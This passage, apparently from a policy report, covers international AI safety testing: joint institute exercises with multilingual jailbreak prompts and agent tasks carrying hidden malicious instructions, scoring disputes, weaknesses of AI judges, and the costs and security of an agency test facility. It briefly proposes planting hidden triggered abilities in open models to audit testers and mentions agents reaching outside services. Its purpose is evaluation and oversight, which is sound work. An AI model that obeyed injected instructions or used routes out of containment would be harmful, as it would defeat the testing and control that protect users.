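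In February 2025 the members tested whether safeguards still work in other languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways of tricking a model, and Singapore tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 with them in ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones to see whether running the models elsewhere changed the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were mostly a little weaker than in English, by at most about 10 to 15%. Most of those figures come from one run per language.

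The UK ran the hacking tests for the February exercise, which included 13,000 prompts from a French collection, with ten attempts at each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members saved time by agreeing on instructions and software before they started. It also warns against treating the results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release, which is the judgement an agency would need the institutes to make.

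The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore ran the fraud and data-leak tests. These included requests to find a fake passport, as well as ordinary errands with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The closed model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average, and a smaller open model in about 23%.

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI) ran the hacking tests on two open models. The Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents this as a contribution of "deep technical expertise". Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference. The set of tasks the testers chose mattered most.

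These testers also found that neither model gained much from more than a million tokens. However, AISI and Irregular soon found newer models that could use up to 50 million. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they also spread one institute's mistake to all the others. If the network had made a million tokens its common limit in July 2025, ten institutes would have underestimated the next models.

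### When two institutes disagree

In the first joint test, three competent teams gave the same model the same questions and got different scores.

| Test of Llama-3.1 405B | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after checks | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On mathematics, the teams shared their code and logs and reviewed them together. They traced the differences in their scores to the software that picked out the model's final answer and to the limit on how long the model could reason. Singapore's score then rose by more than six points. The UK and US scores still differ by 1.6 points, about the most that chance would explain given their margins of 0.6 and 0.5.

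On reading, nobody had made a mistake. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. The 9.4-point gap between the US and UK scores is about 20 times the margins of error, so repeating the tests would not have closed it. The US score is more useful to an agency that wants to know what the model can do, though the UK score may be closer to what a user gets from a short, plain question.

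In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that addresses both problems. Under this guidance, institutes comparing results should always use the same scoring rules and graders. They may give models different instructions to find out what each can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

An agency would face a harder version of this problem, because governments would care about the result. Suppose an agreement obliges states to meet if a model robs the copied bank in more than 10% of attempts. The institute in the developer's home country reports two successes in 50 attempts, or 4%. A foreign institute reports 12 in 50, or 24%. Each government accuses the other of skewing its result for political reasons.

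The agency can first check whether luck explains the gap. If the two institutes had been equally likely to succeed, the home institute would have had two or fewer of the 14 successes only about 0.4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Next, each institute scores the other's records. They find that in two of the foreign institute's successes, the model got in through a fault in the copied network that no real bank would have. That leaves ten successes in 50 attempts, or 20%. They also find that many of the home institute's attempts ended because the model ran out of tokens. So the home institute repeats its test with the foreign institute's tools and token limit, and the model succeeds nine times in 50. The two results, 18% and 20%, are now close, and the model is over the threshold.

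This worked because both institutes could share their records and still had the model. If the home institute's contract with the developer had kept its records secret, or the foreign institute's access had ended, the agency would have had two figures, 4% and 24%, and could only have suspected why they differed. It could adopt the higher figure until someone disproved it, since weak elicitation is more common than a lucky break-in. But a government could exploit that rule by exaggerating the danger of a rival's model, so the agency should accept a high figure only with its supporting records.

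### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues studied whether taking part in a joint test gives an institute any real control over it. They recorded what each of the ten members did in each of the three tests. The US missed the last test, so there were 29 records, 13 of which included documented model runs.

An institute can have two kinds of authority over a test. It has design authority if it decides what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the computers, data, funding and access to models, and nobody else can take them away. In each of the joint tests, the institutes in charge had both kinds.

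Kenya's part grew between the second and third tests. In February 2025 it scored and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, so the test covered crimes that Kenyans worry about. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own system and decided how to score them. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the tests or had the right to rerun its own tasks later.

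Canada is rich but has no documented model runs either, so national income does not fully explain who runs the models. By contrast, the EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and that they can't tell whether Canada and Kenya were shut out or preferred to do other things.

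The study also covers 12 African evaluation projects. Where African teams designed the tests but depended on others for computing power, such as free credits from OpenAI, they never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The distinction between designing tests and running them is still useful for an agency. If the agency wrote its own tests and national institutes ran them, it would be roughly where Kenya was in July 2025, able to choose the questions but unable to repeat a test that looked wrong.

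Whether that matters depends on how well the agency can check the work. The IAEA can rely on outside laboratories because it compares their results. An AI agency could do the equivalent if it had full records from every run and at least one other institute could repeat it.

### Scoring in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Because reading thousands of records takes a long time, the institutes also tried having AI models score them. In July 2025, two AI judges disagreed with human scorers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The human scorers recognised this as a crime, but the AI judges considered the request harmless.

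Errors of this size would make a re-run check unreliable. With Couteau and colleagues' method, a 15% disagreement between a company's AI judge and the agency's human scorers would hide any error of up to 30 percentage points.

Native speakers can catch such errors, and no single government employs enough of them. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises a November 2026 paper by the UN's scientific panel on AI, mentions evidence that safeguards are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. An agency that tested only in English could clear a model that helps fraudsters in Kiswahili. The need for native speakers is the strongest practical case for a broad network, because a wealthy institute can buy chips more easily than it can find fluent speakers of ten languages who also understand AI testing.

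Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes with the most control built scoring tools that worked worst for the languages of the members with the least control. Telugu and Hindi had no member from India to represent them. The records do not show that unequal control caused the errors, since the models probably also had less Telugu and Kiswahili to learn from. But a Kenyan institute in charge of its own scoring would have had the skill and authority to fix the automated judge. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one type of test, including its scoring, and that organisers check automated judges in every language.

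### Shared chips and a global fund

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has also proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. Its initial target is about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration names no donors, Berliner Zeitung reports. The money would have to cover much more than testing, since Mottley also wants every country to be able to build and use AI. But Guterres called for countries to get better at testing AI safety in their own conditions, and said the UN already supports 27 centres for AI capacity-building in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*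 (2026).

Testing would take only a small share of such a fund. On the earlier estimate, a hundred chips could finish AISI's full set of hacking attempts in about 50 hours, or in three weeks if they ran at a tenth of their top speed. The chips would cost $3 million at roughly $30,000 each, a thousandth of the target, though electricity, buildings and staff would add a lot.

The chips would go unused in tests of a closed model, because an institute using the developer's interface needs only money for tokens and the developer's permission. For these tests, a token budget would be more useful to an agency than chips. At $250,000 of tokens per model, 1% of the fund's $3 billion would pay for tests of 120 models.

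Regional pools would be most useful for models that anyone can download, and they might suit Kenya well. Adan and colleagues note that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computers of its own. The African projects in their study often relied on short-lived support, and one had to combine five grants and credit schemes. Members of a regional pool could plan further ahead if they had a written right to use it for several years, which free credits from cloud companies rarely give.

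A regional pool of computing power would not have changed who did the work in one of the African cases. Hospitals in five countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a Spanish team ran on a single ordinary graphics card. The hospitals lacked the specialists and the authority to run the evaluation themselves.

### Dividing the tests

The institutes already split some of the work. Britain led the hacking tests, Singapore led the multilingual ones, and members shared out the analysis in July 2025. An agency could go further and ask each institute to specialise.

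Suppose ten institutes each want the results of ten kinds of test on a new model, and each test costs $100,000, mostly in staff time. If every institute runs every test, the total is $10 million. If each runs one test and shares the result, the total is $1 million, but nobody would notice a fault like the one behind Singapore's first mathematics score, which came to light because two other teams had run the same questions. Having two institutes run each test would cost $2 million and give the agency two results to compare.

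Developers would gain too, since they would not have to answer the same questions from ten institutes. Under a US arrangement with a similar aim, developers could volunteer to have the company Scale AI test their models once, using methods it had developed with the US institute, and then share the results with the network "if desired". An agency that made sharing optional in this way would see mostly the results developers were happy to share.

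Dividing the work also assumes that every institute has access to the model. If the developer gives access to only one, that institute has to run the others' tests, as Singapore did for Kenya. The others would have to share their private test questions with it and rely on its account of what happened. If the institute responsible for hacking tests lost access, as Britain's institute reportedly did for a few weeks in 2026, the agency would have no hacking results unless another institute could take over.

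The European Union already pools testing to some extent, because the AI Office tests on behalf of 27 countries with the backing of the Commission's legal powers. Few other jurisdictions have such powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places that have influence over AI but no frontier developer, and includes the EU among them. Only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study has the power to act on its findings. Institutes without legal powers can produce better evidence together, but they can't force a company to open its model.

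### Evidence from governments

Pooling helps when one institute loses access to a model, for example because it has fallen out with the developer, and a partner can test the model instead. It would not help if the US government told American companies to withhold a model from all foreign testers, because none of the foreign institutes would have access.

An agency that relied on institutes would also be exposed to governments' interests in place of companies'. A government may want its own companies' models to look safe, as the companies do, and a rival's to look dangerous. It may also hide a model's ability to find software flaws, either to repair its own systems first or to attack somebody else's. Even an honest institute may have to withhold its records because they are classified or because it promised the developer secrecy.

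The UN's scientific panel on AI has already faced a similar complaint. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that member states appoint the panel and that its first report names its funders but not the amounts they gave. They add that the panel warns against developers assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. They stress that this doesn't prove that anyone has captured the panel. An agency that compiled reports from national institutes would face the same questions, and could answer some of them by publishing who ran each test, who paid for it and what access the testers had.

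The agency could also test the institutes themselves. It could take a model that anyone can download, train it to show a particular ability only under certain conditions, and send it to every institute without telling them what to look for. Institutes that missed the ability would learn that their tests had a gap, and the agency would know how much weight to give their reports when they found nothing. This would cost little and need no developer's permission. But it would measure only competence, because a government that planned to hide a finding about its own company's model would still have good reason to do well on the test.

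For the most important results, the agency could ask two institutes whose governments have opposing interests to test the same model. Agreement between an American and a Chinese institute would be more convincing than agreement between two allies. China is not in the network, but both countries' institutes could begin with Chinese models that are free to download, since neither would need the other's permission to test them.

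## What would an agency's own testing facility look like?

National institutes can lose access to a model, and their governments may have reasons to hide the institutes' findings. An agency with its own machines and testers could do some of the testing itself. Researchers have proposed international bodies with technical means since at least 2023, but most of their plans are far larger than a testing facility or include no machines.

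### What researchers have proposed

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty that would include an international laboratory for very high-risk AI. Developers could build and run such AI only inside that laboratory. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk until adequate safety measures existed. A separate agency would set standards and monitor compliance.

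A later CIGI paper, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, as a template for the laboratory's rules. It also considers how the laboratory should protect its models and respond to threats to global security. An agency wouldn't have to ask a company for a model that the laboratory had built. But governments would first have to stop companies from doing the same work elsewhere, which is a much bigger demand than requiring them to let testers in.

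*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, but cautions that the method behind these figures is unreliable. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff. The partnership would not inspect anyone else's models.

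The think tank Chatham House describes a laboratory modelled on CERN, which would be closer to a testing facility. It would have its own data centres and privileged access to companies' models and training data, and member governments would fund it directly. Chatham House doesn't estimate what the laboratory would cost or how many chips and staff it would need. It warns that the laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, and so would depend on companies for information about them.

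Two other plans need little or no hardware. Belfield's agency would leave the first tests to national institutes and eventually inspect the largest data centres, perhaps by checking a few random racks for tampering. He gives it no budget, staff numbers or computers of its own. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would accredit the evaluators and assign them to models. The paper leaves open who would pay for it.

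### Four designs

An agency that wanted its own tests of a closed model could build a data centre, install its own machines at the company, rent computers or hire private evaluators.

To run its own data centre, the agency would buy chips, install them in a guarded building in a member country and ask developers to send their weights. Moving the weights would be easy, since they fit on a few drives, but getting the model to work properly might take longer. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design, so the agency would have to buy the same chips or adapt the models to other chips.

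The agency would install a few racks of its own chips at the developer's site, so the weights would not have to leave. It would protect the racks with cameras and tamper-evident seals, as nuclear inspectors do with their equipment. The developer would load the model and the agency would load encrypted questions. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it. A similar lock could let the company approve the length and type of a test without reading the questions. The company would still control the building, its electricity supply and who could enter.

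Renting is the quickest way to get chips, but Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign cloud company could cut off access, read the data or tamper with how a model behaves. The big cloud companies also have a stake in which developers succeed. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google sells cloud computing as well as building its own models. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to let an agency put its weights on Google's machines. A developer would have less reason to object if the agency rented machines from the cloud company that already runs the developer's model.

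Private evaluators such as METR already have the staff, and they can work on the developer's servers or in its offices, as they do in embedded assessments. The agency would decide what they tested and would publish the results.

| | Agency data centre | Sealed machines at the company | Rented cloud | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | High once the weights arrive | Fairly high while the seals hold | Moderate, since the cloud company could interfere | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
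| Security of weights | Adds a copy, and gathers several companies' models in one place | Weights stay in the company's building | Adds a copy on somebody else's machines | No new copy if they use the company's servers |
| Cost | Moderate | Highest if every company needs its own set | Low for occasional use | Fees, but no machines |
| Speed | Slow to build, then a handover for each model | Slow to negotiate, then quick | Days, once the weights are available | As fast as the company gives access |
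| Exposure to a state | The host country, which the agency can choose | The developer's home state | The cloud company's home state | The home states of the evaluator and the developer |

Sealed machines look like the best compromise for closed models, as long as the seals and chips are hard to break. Their main weakness is political, because the United States could order an American company to unplug them.

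A data centre in a neutral country would be less exposed, especially if a treaty gave it legal protection. Chatham House thinks CERN is better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory because it has the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation. But immunity wouldn't stop the host from spying on the building or losing interest in supplying it with power. The chips would also probably come from American companies. Belfield describes a possible feature that would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving signed approval from another party. If exporters required this feature, whoever signed the approvals could switch off the agency's data centre from abroad.

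### Keeping the weights safe

In any design that moves the weights to the agency, the developer will ask whether the agency can protect them better than the company can. Even if it can, a second copy adds to the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one. If the chance of theft in a year is 5% at the company and 2% at the agency, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. The agency's copy adds 1.9 percentage points.

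The simplest remedy is to keep the copy for less time. An agency that erased the weights after 28 days would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the risk, if the risk were spread evenly over the year. But it couldn't retest the model when somebody found a better method. As a compromise, the agency could keep an encrypted copy and let the company hold the key, but it would then need the company's consent to reopen the copy.

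A facility could also limit how much data leaves the building. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the only outgoing connection carried 100 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 55 years to copy all the weights over it. Testers would have to read the longest logs inside the building and take out scores and short notes instead, which would slow them down and make it harder for another institute to check their work.

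The strictest version is an air-gapped facility, whose machines have no connection to any outside network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes this for data centres owned by the US government. An air gap would also help contain the model under test, by closing routes like the one that OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. But testers would have to build every website and service that an agent might need.

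These measures alone are unlikely to stop a determined government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report finding that preventing states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Belfield likewise expects companies to need advice from their intelligence agencies to reach the highest security levels. An international agency has no intelligence service, so it would have to rely on a member state's, and the other members might suspect that state of stealing the weights.

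An agency with more member countries would probably have more people to watch. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists the larger number of actors as a possible weakness of an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Belfield ranks a project run by one government as the most secure, followed by one shared by allies and then a private one. He is ranking projects that build models, but his ranking suggests that a well-run agency could be safer than a company, though less safe than the US government. An agency that included both China and the United States would find it harder to convince either country that the model weights it held were safe.

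### What a small facility would cost

The sketch below is for a data centre that could test about 12 models a year. It uses round numbers that an agency would have to replace with real price quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 at $30,000 each, replaced after four years | $1.92 million |
| Servers, network and storage | Half the price of the chips, replaced after four years | $0.96 million |
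| Secure building | $5 million to fit out, spread over four years | $1.25 million |
| Electricity | 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, all year, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $0.47 million |
| Outside security checks | Fixed sum | $2 million |
| Staff | 60 people at $250,000 each, including pensions and travel | $15 million |
| Tokens for tests on developers' servers | 12 models at $250,000 each | $3 million |
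| **Total** | | **$24.6 million** |

Staff account for 61% of the total. The costs that arise only because the agency has its own machines, including the building and its protection, come to $6.6 million a year, or 27% of the total. The agency would still need a token budget to attack each company's filters and monitoring on the company's own servers.

If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a model with two trillion weights needs at least 25 chips, and perhaps 40 to leave room for working memory. The facility could run about six copies at once. If each token takes a trillion operations, as guessed earlier, and each chip does 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the facility would need about eight days to run the UK institute's 355 hacking attempts at their full token limit. It would finish much sooner if the machines could store and reuse most of the text that agents re-read.

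Longer tasks would be difficult for the facility to run. On the same assumptions, 299 attempts at a task that takes a billion tokens would occupy all 256 chips for about 135 days. Even if reuse cut the work by nine-tenths, the attempts would take about two weeks.

Doubling the number of chips would add about $3.4 million a year, or 14%. Security could add much more. If protection against a hostile state required a $50 million building and twice the staff, the annual cost would rise to about $51 million.

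Renting 256 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $18,400 a day. Buying and running the hardware would cost about $3.35 million a year, which would be cheaper only if the agency used it for more than about 180 days a year. Sealed machines would cost more than a single data centre. Five developers with 64 chips each would need 320 chips, and many would sit idle between models.

The agency could also borrow chips. Abecassis and colleagues list Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 chips, and 256 chips would be about 1% of it. Borrowing them would save the agency less than $3 million a year in hardware, but the agency would have to trust the operators with its test questions. Borrowing makes more sense for testing models that anyone can download than for testing models whose weights must stay secret.

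### The case against building one

The most obvious objection is that the facility might have little to test. If developers refused to hand over their weights, the agency would have paid for a data centre and would still be testing closed models on the developers' servers. An international data centre would not give the agency a right to any model, and the extra money that Britain promised its institute came with no such right either.

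The facility would also repeat work that national institutes already do. Their governments pay for testers, tools and agreements with developers, and the agency would compete with the institutes for the same few specialists. Chatham House expects recruitment to be difficult, because researchers may prefer to work where the most capable models are. It also worries that moving safety researchers away from the companies would make it harder for them to notice risks as they arise. This concern matters most when judging how a company uses its models internally, because testers in a separate building can't see that use.

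Belfield notes that advanced chips can fall behind within a few years or even months. Testing doesn't require the newest chips, so the agency could keep its machines longer than a developer would. But newer models may need more memory than those machines have, and a developer might write its software for chips the agency doesn't have. Tests also go out of date, as the UK's hacking tasks did when recent models began to solve nearly all of them. The agency would therefore need to budget for replacing both hardware and tests after the facility is built.

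The $6.6 million a year for machines could be spent on enforcement instead. It would pay for 26 more inspectors at $250,000 each, who could interview staff, examine logs and check companies' reports. *A Proposal for an International Governance System for Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, relies on trade for enforcement. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from countries that the new organisation had not certified, and might also stop selling specialised chips to those countries. Such a ban would probably put more pressure on a reluctant government than an unfavourable test result would.

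Chatham House acknowledges that a CERN for AI might turn out to be "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". Expense seems the least serious of these concerns for a small testing facility, because its chips and servers would cost about a five-hundredth of the $5.7 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster of 2026. An agency can also add chips one rack at a time, whereas CERN's collider took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers to build.

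### The case for building one

An agency with its own staff and machines could test models consistently for years. It could keep old models as a baseline and retest them whenever its methods improved, which would show whether a jump in scores came from a new model or a better test. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so an agency that only had access to their servers could not keep making this comparison.

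An agency's own machines would also protect its test questions better than a contract with the developer does. A set of tests that costs $2 million to build costs $2 million per model if it leaks after one use, but about $167,000 per model if it stays secret for 12. Any agency that reuses a few such sets would save more than the extra hardware costs. Some questions would still leak as staff left and governments read the reports.

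The best argument for the facility is that it would let the agency contradict a company. Suppose a developer reports a 5% success rate at the copied bank, the agency finds 20%, and the developer blames the agency's tools. If the agency ran its test through the company's interface, it may be unable to repeat the test because the model has changed or the account has closed. If it holds the weights, it can repeat the test in front of observers from both sides and let another institute repeat it too.

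The facility would be better at disproving a company's claims about what its model can't do than at confirming them. If a company says its model can't carry out a robbery, one success shows that the claim is false, but a run of failures doesn't show that it is true.

Some of the facility's benefits don't depend on developers' cooperation. Models that anyone can download need testing, and the agency could run them without permission. It could also use its machines to build new tests, and to hide abilities in open models to check whether national institutes find them without being told. Frazier concludes in *Prioritizing International AI Research* that an international body is better suited to research on AI risk than a national one. For these purposes, the agency could start with fewer chips and a cheaper building than the sketch assumes, since it would have no secret weights to guard. It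 could add the expensive security when a developer agreed to hand over its weights.

### Who pays the evaluators?

An agency with 60 staff would still need outside specialists, for instance in biology or in languages none of them speak. At present, developers usually choose their evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that if the law required every model to pass an evaluation and let developers pick the evaluator, those with lower standards could take business from stricter ones because they would be easier to satisfy.

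The damage builds up even if nobody is corrupt. An evaluator who expects to lose work by finding a problem tends to look less hard and to interpret ambiguous results favorably. Because fewer problems turn up, investing in better methods seems less necessary. Staff also get used to models passing, which makes it harder for anyone to raise an alarm. Some evaluators may report a few minor faults to look rigorous.

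Under the consortium plan, developers could pay for evaluations but would not choose the evaluators. The consortium would assign each model to several accredited evaluators according to their strengths, and set the prices. It could pay more for work on neglected risks to attract evaluators to them. Fixed prices would stop evaluators from undercutting each other, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this might need an exemption from US antitrust law. They also considered hiding the evaluators' identities from developers, but doubted that this would work in such a small field. At least one of the 15 worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and evaluators would probably get more work under the plan.

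The easiest way for an international agency to use companies' money would be a levy not tied to any particular test. If the leading developers had a combined revenue of $150 billion a year, a levy of about 0.016% would cover the whole $24.6 million. Each company would owe the same amount whether its model did well or badly, and the agency would hire the evaluators. The agency would still depend on the companies' success, and it would need governments to collect the levy, since a developer could stop paying a voluntary one after a bad report.

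Member states could pay instead, but they have interests too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that governments subsidising the consortium could force decisions on it by threatening to cut its funding. CERN's members contribute in proportion to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Some of the larger contributors have sought more influence in return, mostly without success. If one state paid a quarter of the agency's budget and withdrew, the agency would lose $6.15 million a year, nearly as much as its machines, building and security would cost. A mixture of national contributions and a levy, with a year's spending held in reserve, would make it harder for any one payer to threaten the agency.

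Evaluators can also receive benefits other than fees, such as METR's free use of companies' products. The $3 million for tokens in the sketch would let an agency pay the normal price. The agency could also bar evaluators from working for a company for a year or two after assessing it, if enough qualified people would accept those terms.
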